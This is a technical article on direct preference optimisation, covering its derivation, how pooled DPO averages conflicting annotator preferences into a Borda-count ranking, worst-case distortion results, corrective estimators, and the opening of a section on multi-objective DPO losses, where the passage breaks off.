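# Multi-objective and personalised direct preference optimisation

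## What does direct preference optimisation do, and whose preferences does it assume?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains language models on human comparisons. People mark which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and training raises the model's probability of giving the preferred answer relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a reward model to score answers and then trains the language model by trial and error to produce answers that score highly.

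DPO is still regularly used, usually as one of several training stages. The open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 go through supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers), then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). *Limite 1B* (2026), the developers' report on a small model released in November 2026, also describes a short DPO run before reinforcement learning.

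Basic direct preference optimisation treats every comparison as if it came from one set of preferences. But annotators differ, and a single annotator may want an answer to have qualities that conflict. Researchers have since built extensions that combine several objectives or adapt to individual users. It is an open question how far a single model can represent conflicting preferences rather than just average them.

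### From comparisons to a loss

A training example consists of a prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. Suppose the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. One answer gives three lines of instructions, and the other is a careful page on fibres, solvents and ventilation. The annotator picks the short answer, and the example records nothing else about the annotator's preferences.

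To learn from such choices DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It posits that each answer has a numerical reward $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes, and that the chance of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

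Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

The next ingredient is a statement of what a good model would do with these rewards. A model that simply chased the highest reward would end up giving one answer to each prompt, and it could drift into strange text on which the reward estimates are worthless. RLHF and DPO therefore share an objective with a penalty in it. Write $\pi$ for the policy (the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers) and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, the frozen starting point. The objective is

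$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for each answer and the reference model's. If the reference model splits evenly between two answers and the trained policy splits 80/20, the divergence is $0.8\ln 1.6 + 0.2\ln 0.4 \approx 0.19$. It is zero if the two agree exactly. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalises this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for one summarisation task.

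This objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define a new distribution that absorbs the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is at its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. To obtain $\pi^*$, we multiply each of the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale the results to sum to one.

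The rescaling is the difficulty. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, and no computer can enumerate those. DPO gets round this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\,\big(\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels in the subtraction, and everything left is a probability that a language model can compute. With the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, what remains of the reward is called the implicit reward:

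$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of the observed choices under this reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

DPO needs no separate reward model, because the language model's own probabilities encode the implicit reward. Each training step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and the step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair worse. The factor that scales the step is 0.05 if the implicit reward of $y_w$ is 3 higher than that of $y_l$, and 0.95 if it is 3 lower. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this factor, the model could degenerate.

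### One reward function for everybody

The reward $r^*(x,y)$ depends on the prompt and the answer, but not on who is judging. Rafailov and colleagues treat the whole dataset as a sample from a single preference distribution. They prove that, if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the implicit reward can express any reward function compatible with Bradley–Terry, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. DPO can therefore fit any such reward function, but it fits only one to the whole dataset. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, call this homogeneous preference alignment, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, list the assumption of uniform preferences among the data problems of conventional DPO.

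The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement only as chance. Suppose 70% of the labels on the carpet question favour the recipe. The fitted reward gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, whether every annotator chooses the recipe 70% of the time or 70% of annotators always choose it and the rest never do. In the second case, the fitted reward function describes none of the annotators, and we cannot distinguish the two cases from one anonymous label per annotator. Disagreement on this scale is common. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite rates of 23% and 37% from two earlier labelling projects, even with trained labellers.

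### Two sources of conflict

Some conflicts between preferences occur within one person. Someone with a stained carpet wants an answer that is useful, short and safe, but the most useful answer may be neither the shortest nor the safest. Each quality on which people judge answers is an objective, and a pair of answers yields a separate preference for each objective. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, counted how often these preferences contradict each other in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people score answers on several qualities. Helpfulness and correctness favoured different answers in only 2.7% of pairs, while helpfulness and concision did so in 77.4%, because annotators usually rated the more helpful answer as wordier. The amount of conflict a multi-objective method has to resolve therefore depends heavily on which objectives it combines.

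Studying this kind of conflict requires a label for each objective. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset whose annotators judged separately which answer was more helpful and which was more harmless. In an ordinary preference dataset, these judgments are already merged before training begins.

Other conflicts are between people, as when one user would always choose the recipe and another would always choose the careful page. Labelling each objective separately does not capture this disagreement if everyone's labels are pooled. The data must record who made each comparison and include enough comparisons per person to show a pattern. PRISM, a dataset that links participants' profiles to their feedback on conversations, is one example. The choice of answers shown to annotators also matters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*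 (2025) draws on decades of research into opinion polling to point out that the choice of options in a survey can strongly affect the conclusions about a population. Recording who made a comparison helps little if both answers express the same view.

The two sources overlap. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes that annotators may disagree because they emphasise different objectives, have different expertise or apply different norms. Differences in emphasis can be described by a short list of numbers recording how much each person cares about each objective. Differences in expertise and norms are harder to describe this way, because two people can care equally about harmlessness and still disagree over which answer is harmful.

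### Trade-offs between objectives

That short list of numbers is a trade-off vector, $w$, with one non-negative entry per objective and entries that sum to one. Linear scalarisation weights the rewards by these entries and adds them into a single reward, $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots$. The KL-penalised objective then applies as before. Zhou and colleagues describe this as the standard strategy. It produces a family of models, one for each trade-off vector.

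The table lists five imaginary models with their average scores out of ten for helpfulness and harmlessness. The last three columns give each model's scalarised score under three trade-off vectors, with helpfulness listed first in each vector.

| Model | Helpful | Harmless | w = (0.9, 0.1) | w = (0.5, 0.5) | w = (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 9 | 2 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Brisk | 8 | 4 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
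| Balanced | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Clumsy | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cautious | 2 | 9 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 8.3 |

Balanced beats Clumsy on both objectives, so nobody has a reason to choose Clumsy. The other four form the Pareto front, the set of models for which no alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another. Which of the four is best depends on the trade-off vector. Blunt suits someone who cares mostly about helpfulness, Cautious suits someone who cares mostly about harmlessness, and Balanced suits someone in between.

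Brisk is on the front, yet no trade-off vector selects it. It outscores Balanced only when the weight on helpfulness is above 0.75, and at those weights Blunt outscores both. (Using Blunt for half the prompts and Balanced for the rest would average 8 and 4.5, which beats Brisk.) Linear scalarisation can thus miss members of a finite set of models that some users might reasonably want. Trade-off vectors also face a philosophical objection. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) observes that many philosophers who believe in a plurality of values deny that values can be traded off on a common scale. Methods built on a trade-off vector assume that they can.

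### Three senses of representing conflicting preferences

A model can represent conflicting preferences in different ways, and Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In a hypothetical city, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change.

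Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable views in one answer. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of opinions a public finds acceptable. On the city question, the model would set out all three positions. Steerable pluralism means answering from whichever perspective someone specifies. If told to put access for people with limited mobility first, the model would argue coherently from that priority. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the population does, so over many samples half the replies would favour broad expansion.

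A model that is pluralistic in one sense may not be in the others. For example, a model that always lists three views never gives one of them alone in half its answers. A model can also match a population's overall frequencies while misrepresenting every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case in which two equally large groups choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model that swaps these figures still gets the overall share exactly right. They also separate personalisation from pluralism, arguing that predicting one user's tastes does not show how well a model covers a population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) instead classes personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism. This broader classification is more convenient for DPO because a user and a stated perspective can enter the loss in the same way.

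DPO can account for differences between people through the prompt, because nothing in the derivation restricts $x$ to the user's question. The prompt can also contain a trade-off vector, a description of a perspective or a learned representation of a user. Since both answers in a pair share this extended prompt, $Z(x)$ still cancels, and a single reward function can take different values for different people. Steerable pluralism is therefore the form of pluralism that DPO can target directly, provided each comparison includes the right conditioning information.

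Without those conditions, training can erode steerability. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models towards one side of cultural-value disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism, and then instructed them to answer from the other side. The models were highly steerable in both directions at first but became steadily less so under DPO, RLHF and supervised fine-tuning. Steerability fell further when training kept the model less close to its starting point. In most of the failures, the model also could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view, and further training on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost steerability. Because the training data were deliberately one-sided, the experiments isolate a mechanism but do not estimate how far it operates in commercial models.

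DPO can achieve Overton pluralism only indirectly. If annotators prefer answers that lay out several views, the loss will favour such answers, as it would any other trait they liked. But Sorensen and colleagues warn that people tend to prefer assertive answers, which pushes the model away from laying out several views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to pursue this goal instead.

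Distributional pluralism is the poorest fit, as the closed-form optimum shows. For two answers, the policy's odds equal the reference model's odds multiplied by the preference odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, a 55% preference becomes an 88% chance of giving the favoured answer, and a 70% preference becomes a 99.98% chance. Xiao and colleagues show that the optimum reproduces the preference frequencies when $\beta = 1$ and the reference model is uniform over answers, but no real language model is uniform in this way. Whether reproducing the frequencies is desirable depends on the question. Rafailov and colleagues remark that if half the population believes a misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it half the time.

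If the goal is to match the distribution of opinions in a population, the loss needs another term. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) train the model to begin with a token that stands for an opinion, and they fit each token's probability directly to that opinion's share of the population. A DPO loss then teaches the model to write a response that fits the opinion. In their experiments with two small models, ordinary DPO moved the distribution of opinions further from the target as training went on, while the two-part loss moved it closer.

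## What does ordinary DPO learn when people disagree?

Pooled DPO is ordinary DPO trained on everyone's comparisons together, with no record of who made them. It learns a single implicit reward for each answer by averaging people's choice probabilities rather than the rewards they would give. The logistic function that turns rewards into probabilities is curved, so the two kinds of averaging can rank answers differently.

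Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove the simplest version of this result in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. If the reward of every answer can vary freely, the fitted probability that one answer beats another equals the first answer's share of the votes on that pair. They call this majority voting, although the formula gives a vote share, not a winner-takes-all result. The policy then exaggerates the majority's lead when $\beta$ is small, as calculated earlier.

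Li and colleagues also prove that, when two groups differ, the pooled probability is further from the minority's true preference than from the majority's. Suppose 70% of annotators choose the short carpet recipe with probability 0.9 and the rest choose it with probability 0.1. The pooled probability is 0.66, which is 0.24 from the majority's and 0.56 from the minority's. If the majority grows to 90%, the distances become 0.08 and 0.72.

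Besides the problem of group size, pooling discards most of the information about how strongly people feel. Let $\Delta_u$ be the reward gap between two answers for user type $u$, where a user type is a group of people who share one reward function. The pooled vote share is $\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)]$, but pooled DPO treats it as $\sigma(\mathbb{E}_u[\Delta_u])$, the vote share of a single person with the average reward gap. The logistic function flattens as gaps grow, so tripling a gap from 1 to 3 less than doubles its effect on the vote.

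Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an extreme case in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Nine tenths of a population slightly prefer one answer, giving it a reward of 1 and the other 0.5. The remaining tenth find the first answer offensive and give it −10 and the other 0.5. The first answer has a lower average reward than the second (−0.1 versus 0.5), yet it wins 56% of the votes. Changing the −10 to −1,000 would barely change that share.

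### Ranking by Borda count

The vote-share result is exact when each answer appears in only one pair. With three or more answers in overlapping pairs, a single reward per answer cannot always reproduce every vote share, even if each person follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. DPO then has to compromise between pairs, and the compromise matches the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

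An answer's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to an alternative drawn from the data. Let $D$ be the distribution that supplies the dataset's answers to a prompt, and let $P(y \succ y')$ be the share of the population's votes that $y$ wins against $y'$. With unlimited data, the DPO loss reaches its minimum when its derivative with respect to each answer's implicit reward is zero. That condition works out as

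$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[\sigma(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y'))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] = \text{Borda}(y)$$

The left-hand side is the fitted chance that $y$ beats a random alternative. It increases with $\hat r(y)$ and depends on nothing else about $y$, so the answer with the higher Borda count always has the higher implicit reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the identity to Zermelo and credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating the result for RLHF. Shirali and colleagues adapted it to DPO.

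The ranking applies to the implicit reward, not to the policy's probabilities, so an answer with the highest Borda count can remain rare if the reference model almost never gives it. The proof also assumes that each answer's reward can change independently, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all answers. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that a reward model restricted in this way can rank one answer above another even when every annotator preferred the second.

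If everyone has the same reward function, the Borda count ranks answers by their reward, whatever the distribution $D$.

### A worked example with three summary lengths

Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader who judge summaries by length. Type A strongly favours long summaries, type B strongly favours short ones, and type C slightly prefers medium ones. The Borda counts below assume that each length is drawn a third of the time and that a length compared with itself scores one half.

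| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average reward | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.9% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.2% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.9% |

When medium is compared with short, types A and C each have a reward gap of 1 in favour of medium, so each chooses it 73.1% of the time. Type B has a gap of 3 in favour of short, so it chooses medium 4.7% of the time. These probabilities average 50.3%. Medium is also chosen over long 50.3% of the time, with A and B exchanged, while short and long tie at 50%. DPO therefore ranks medium first, although medium has the lowest average reward.

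The curve of the logistic function explains the reversal. In rewards, the two mild preferences for medium add up to 2, which is less than type B's 3. In votes, the mild preferences add 23.1 percentage points each, for a total of 46.2, while type B's strong preference subtracts only 45.3.

The margin is so small that distinguishing 50.3% from an even split at two standard errors would take about 100,000 comparisons of medium with short. The fitted gap in implicit reward is 0.013, so with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives all three lengths equally often, DPO would produce medium summaries 36% of the time and each of the others 32%. The policy that is optimal for average reward would produce medium summaries less than 2% of the time. The more serious error is that two strong, opposite preferences have almost cancelled out, leaving a model that is nearly indifferent to length.

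The result also depends on how decisive the readers are. If we double every reward, the ranking by average reward stays the same, but medium's vote share rises to 58.8%. If we halve every reward, the share falls to 47.6% and DPO ranks medium last, as average reward does.

### The choice of alternatives changes the ranking

Because the Borda count averages over the alternatives in the data, changing how often each alternative appears can change the ranking. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common types of people. Type A gives three answers rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and type B gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average reward, at 5. When the third answer makes up 2% of the sampled answers and the other two are equally common, DPO also ranks the second answer highest. At 4%, DPO ranks the first highest. The first and second answers almost tie when compared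 with each other, but the first beats the third 57% of the time and the second beats it only 52% of the time. More comparisons with the third answer therefore help the first. Collecting more data does not solve this, because the calculation already assumes infinite data.

This sensitivity matters in practice because language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-duplicates can change the learned rewards of unrelated answers. They describe a correction by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives an answer less weight when many others are similar to it. The correction requires a measure of distance between answers, so someone still has to decide which differences matter.

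To see how often sampling matters with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They grouped respondents by political leaning, estimated each group's rewards from the options it chose, and calculated Borda counts under different sampling distributions. For 306 questions (20%), some change from uniform sampling altered the Borda ranking, and for 136 of these it altered the top choice. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to alter the ranking. On one question about buying an electric vehicle, "not at all likely" had the highest average reward, but the next option up had the highest Borda count under uniform sampling.

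These figures measure how easily the rankings change when one deliberately searches for a distribution that changes them, so they do not mean that DPO would get 20% of questions wrong. Shirali and colleagues report that the Borda count and average reward agreed on most questions, possibly because the groups often gave similar answers. Respondents also answered survey questions about themselves rather than comparing pairs of texts, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in language model training.

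### Why anonymous votes cannot reveal average reward

A better loss function cannot recover average reward from anonymous comparisons, because populations with different average rewards can produce identical votes. For example, everyone in one town might choose answer 1 over answer 2 with probability 0.55. In another town, 60% of people might choose answer 1 with probability 0.9 and the other 40% with probability 0.025. Answer 1 receives 55% of the votes in both towns, but its average reward is 0.20 higher than answer 2's in the first town and 0.15 lower in the second.

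Shirali and colleagues prove a general version. They take any population, multiply everyone's rewards by a large number, such as 1,000, and add indifferent people until the original members make up only one in 1,000. The average reward of each answer is unchanged, but nearly every vote is now random. Since this works for any starting population, populations with every possible ranking of the answers by average reward can produce almost identical data, and no algorithm can do better than guess the ranking.

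*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording how long each choice takes. It uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold, and a stronger preference produces a faster decision. Under this model, response times and anonymous choices together identify the average reward, even if each person makes only one choice. The method assumes that everyone shares the same threshold. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues tested it on synthetic data and on an experiment about choices over time, but not on comparisons of language model answers. They note that standard preference datasets do not yet record response times.

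### What two labels from one person add

Linking labels from the same person is another way to measure strength of preference. Suppose each person in the two imaginary towns judges the same pair twice, independently. A person's two judgments match 50.5% of the time in the first town and 87% of the time in the second, a difference we couldn't detect from single votes.

Shirali and colleagues use such links to correct the DPO loss. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average reward gap, a Taylor expansion gives

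$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u[\Delta_u]$$

Ordinary DPO uses only the first term on the right. Their first-order corrected DPO adds the variance term, multiplied by an adjustable strength $\alpha$, whose theoretical value is 1.

An additional model, trained on pairs of comparisons labelled by the same person, is used to estimate the variance. The two comparisons may have different prompts, and the model predicts the probability that one person makes both of two given choices. Applying it to the same comparison twice gives the average squared choice probability across people. Subtracting the square of the average probability gives the variance in choice probability, and dividing this by the squared slope of the logistic function gives the approximate variance in rewards.

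In the summary example, the average reward gap between medium and short is −0.33, so ordinary DPO would predict that medium receives 41.7% of the votes. With the exact variance and $\alpha = 1$, the corrected formula gives 48.9%, which is much nearer to the true 50.3% but still too low. A model fitted with this formula would still rank medium first.

The correction did better in a synthetic experiment by Shirali and colleagues. They arranged 40 possible answers in a circle and created three types, each with a different favourite position. The optimal policy for average reward favoured the two outer positions, while DPO favoured the middle one. Corrected DPO already favoured the outer positions at $\alpha = 1$, and larger values brought it closer to the optimum.

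Exact recovery generally takes more than two labels. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study what happens when each person compares the same pair several times. If a person chooses an answer with probability $p$, the reward gap behind that choice is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}$$

One of their estimators uses $d$ votes per person to estimate the first $d$ terms of this series without bias. With one vote per person, it gives the ordinary vote margin. A second vote multiplies that margin by 1.5, because $p^2 - (1-p)^2$ equals $p - (1-p)$, so the ranking stays the same. A third vote can change the ranking. In the summary example, it moves short and long just ahead of medium, with an estimated gap of 0.004 compared with a true gap of 0.33.

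Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of votes needed per person grows with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking must detect, and that no method can improve on this rate. Even a few votes per person may be hard to obtain. Aiyer and Shao note that the January 2024 data from LM Arena, a website where users compare language models, contained about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user.

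Stronger assumptions reduce the number of comparisons needed from each annotator. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per annotator can identify the whole distribution of types if rewards have a suitable linear structure. This result is one starting point for methods that recover the groups themselves.

### Learning only from unanimous pairs

Suppose instead that we know the user types, that they are equally common, and that one member of each type labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that a simple change to DPO can then recover the policy that maximises average reward. The modified method uses only the pairs on which all the types agree.

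The reason follows from the Bradley–Terry model. The odds that one type prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$ are $e^{\Delta_u}$. Multiplying across the types gives the odds that they all choose $y_2$ rather than all choosing $y_1$, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } y_2)}{P(\text{all choose } y_1)} = \prod_u e^{\Delta_u} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

The sum of the gaps is the average gap times the number of types. The consistent loss, which finds the right policy given enough data, is therefore the DPO loss on unanimous pairs, with the difference in implicit rewards multiplied by the number of types. In the summary example, medium wins 50.3% of individual votes against short but 27% of unanimous ones, so the loss correctly ranks short higher.

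This approach discards a large amount of data. The three types in the example agree on medium versus short only 9.4% of the time, and on short versus long only 1.8%. Shirali and colleagues prove that with four or more types, any consistent loss that depends on a pair only through the trained policy and the reference model must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. This is because populations with the same average reward gap can split in very different proportions, so an adjustment based on split votes that is right for one population would be wrong for another. With four or more types, the only adjustment that is right for all populations is zero.

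One experiment tested the consistent loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on a dialogue dataset relabelled by three artificial annotator types that preferred long, short and medium-length text. Ordinary DPO ranked 67.4% of test pairs in the same order as the true average reward, compared with 71.7% for the consistent loss. The figures for a separate reward model were 89.6% and 93.9%.

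The improvement of 4.3 percentage points required much more labelling. The researchers resampled the three types' labels on each pair until they agreed, so the consistent loss lost no pairs to disagreement. With the same number of individual labels, its advantage might shrink or disappear. Using a separate reward model made a far larger difference than the choice of loss, about 22 points with either loss. Shirali and colleagues suggest a less wasteful method that gives up direct optimisation. It trains a reward model for each type, averages their scores, uses the averages to relabel the data, and then runs DPO.

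### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost, at worst, by learning from pooled comparisons. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, so a distortion of 3 means that users receive, on average, a third of the utility they could have had. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1. A parameter, here called $\kappa$ to avoid confusion with DPO's $\beta$, determines how strongly a person's choices depend on differences in utility. At $\kappa = 5$, a person chooses an answer with utility 1 over an answer with utility 0 in 99.3% of comparisons.

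With one comparison per person, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

in some cases when there are many possible answers. This is about 2.5 at $\kappa = 5$ and approaches $\kappa/2$ as $\kappa$ grows. The proof imagines a small minority who get utility 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others, and a majority who get a very small utility from every answer except the special one. The groups can be sized so that every comparison is an even split. The special answer then has the highest average utility, but the votes contain no trace of it.

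DPO can do worse than this minimum. With no limit on how far it can move from the reference model, it selects the Borda winner. Its worst-case distortion is then at least about $\kappa$ for large $\kappa$ and at most the square of the expression above (6.4 at $\kappa = 5$). With a limit on the KL divergence, the distortion can grow exponentially in $\kappa$. It is unbounded if the two answers in each comparison are sampled in a correlated way.

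The exponential case involves three answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with nearly all comparisons against $c$. Most people like $c$ best and get a little utility from $a$ and none from $b$, while a tiny minority want only $b$. Both $a$ and $b$ usually lose to $c$, but $b$ loses slightly less often because of the minority's choices, so DPO ranks $b$ above $a$. If the reference model almost never produces $c$, the KL limit prevents the trained policy from producing it often either. The policy therefore nearly always gives $b$, which almost nobody wants.

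This example depends on a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the reference model gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) shows that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. In RLHF with capped rewards, distortion grows only in proportion to $\kappa$ when the compared answers are sampled from the reference model, and this is the best possible rate up to a constant. Sampling comparisons from the reference model is therefore a sensible precaution, although the result covers capped RLHF and does not automatically extend to DPO.

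Gölz and colleagues find that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves exactly the minimum distortion, with or without a mismatch. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of the votes, on average, against those of any other policy within the same KL limit, and it does not assign a reward to each answer.

### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) offers a remedy that needs neither user identities nor repeated labels. The paper first analyses standard reward learning, assuming that rewards are linear in an answer's features and that the feature differences between answers are normally distributed. The fitted reward is then an average that weights each person in proportion to the variance of their choices, so people who hesitate between answers count most and those with very firm preferences have almost no influence.

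The sign estimator replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with a count of errors, choosing the reward function that agrees with the most votes regardless of the size of the reward gaps. It recovers the correct order of average rewards if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that for every person who likes an answer more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount. Two answers with equal average rewards then split the vote evenly, because opposite deviations cancel, and if one answer has a higher average reward, the majority always prefers it.

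Aouad and colleagues tested the method on simulated personas calibrated to real users, without imposing symmetry. The angle between the estimated and true average preference directions in feature space fell from 63° to 41°, and disagreement with the population's true preferences fell from 12% to 8%.

The symmetry assumption fails in the examples that make pooled DPO look worst. In the summary example, two types mildly prefer medium to short and one strongly prefers short, so the deviations are lopsided. Medium wins a narrow majority against both alternatives, so the sign estimator would rank it first, as DPO does. Aouad and colleagues motivate their work with a case in which 70% of people slightly prefer an option that the other 30% strongly dislike. The sign estimator makes the same choice as standard training in this case too, because with only two options both methods favour the one with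 more votes. The sign estimator can improve on standard training when many pairs share the same parameters and disagreement is roughly balanced, but it cannot protect a minority with unusually strong preferences.

### Is average reward the right target?

All these criticisms treat average reward as the correct standard. Shirali and colleagues defend that standard. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards leaves its choices unchanged, so they argue that a method for combining types should give the same ranking whatever these constants are. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the rewards meets this requirement. Weighting every person equally gives the average. The requirement rules out maximising the reward of the worst-off type, because the arbitrary constants would determine which type is worst off.

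Comparing the size of reward gaps between people also requires assuming that people who feel equally strongly choose equally consistently. In the Bradley–Terry model, more consistent choices imply a stronger preference, so a decisive person counts as caring more. If types A and B in the summary example are twice as consistent as type C for the same strength of feeling, their true rewards are half of those in the table, and all three lengths tie at an average of 0.67. If they are more than twice as consistent, medium has the highest true average reward. The choice data would be identical in every case.

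Echenique and colleagues place this problem in the theory of social choice. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no voting procedure satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. They cite d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), who trace the theorem to the assumption that different people's utilities cannot be compared. Allowing some comparison makes averaging possible. The response-time method of Echenique and colleagues does not avoid the issue, because it assumes that everyone has the same decision threshold, which amounts to assuming that everyone is equally consistent.

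The Borda count also has arguments in its favour. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that it has strong guarantees in classical voting theory, including that it never ranks an answer below one that everybody likes less. It can, however, go against the majority on some pairs. Halpern and colleagues explain that it tends to favour answers with broad acceptance over those that divide people, which some will see as fair and others as bland. In the summary example, medium is nobody's least favourite length, while a short summary gives two thirds of readers a reward of zero, so someone who cares about equality could reasonably choose medium. But these arguments do not justify a different winner just because a third answer appeared in 4% of the samples instead of 2%.

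When everyone must receive the same answer, as may be appropriate for matters of safety or fact, we need some rule for combining their preferences. But different readers can receive summaries of different lengths. In the example, any single length gives an average reward of at most 1.33. If a model could identify each reader's type, as personalised DPO tries to do, it could give everyone their favourite length and achieve an average of 3.

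## How can several objectives be put into one DPO loss?

Suppose annotators judge answers separately for helpfulness and for safety, and a developer wants one model that balances the two according to a trade-off vector $w$. The developer can add up the DPO losses of the two datasets, or add up the two rewards and derive a new loss from the total. Zhou and colleagues took the second approach with multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO). The two approaches can produce different models, because averaging probabilities is not the same as averaging rewards.

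### Adding the losses

Let $\mathcal{D}_i$ be the dataset of comparisons made for objective $i$. The simplest combined loss multiplies each dataset's DPO loss by the matching entry of the trade-off vector and adds the results:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LW}} = \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta;\mathcal{D}_i)$$

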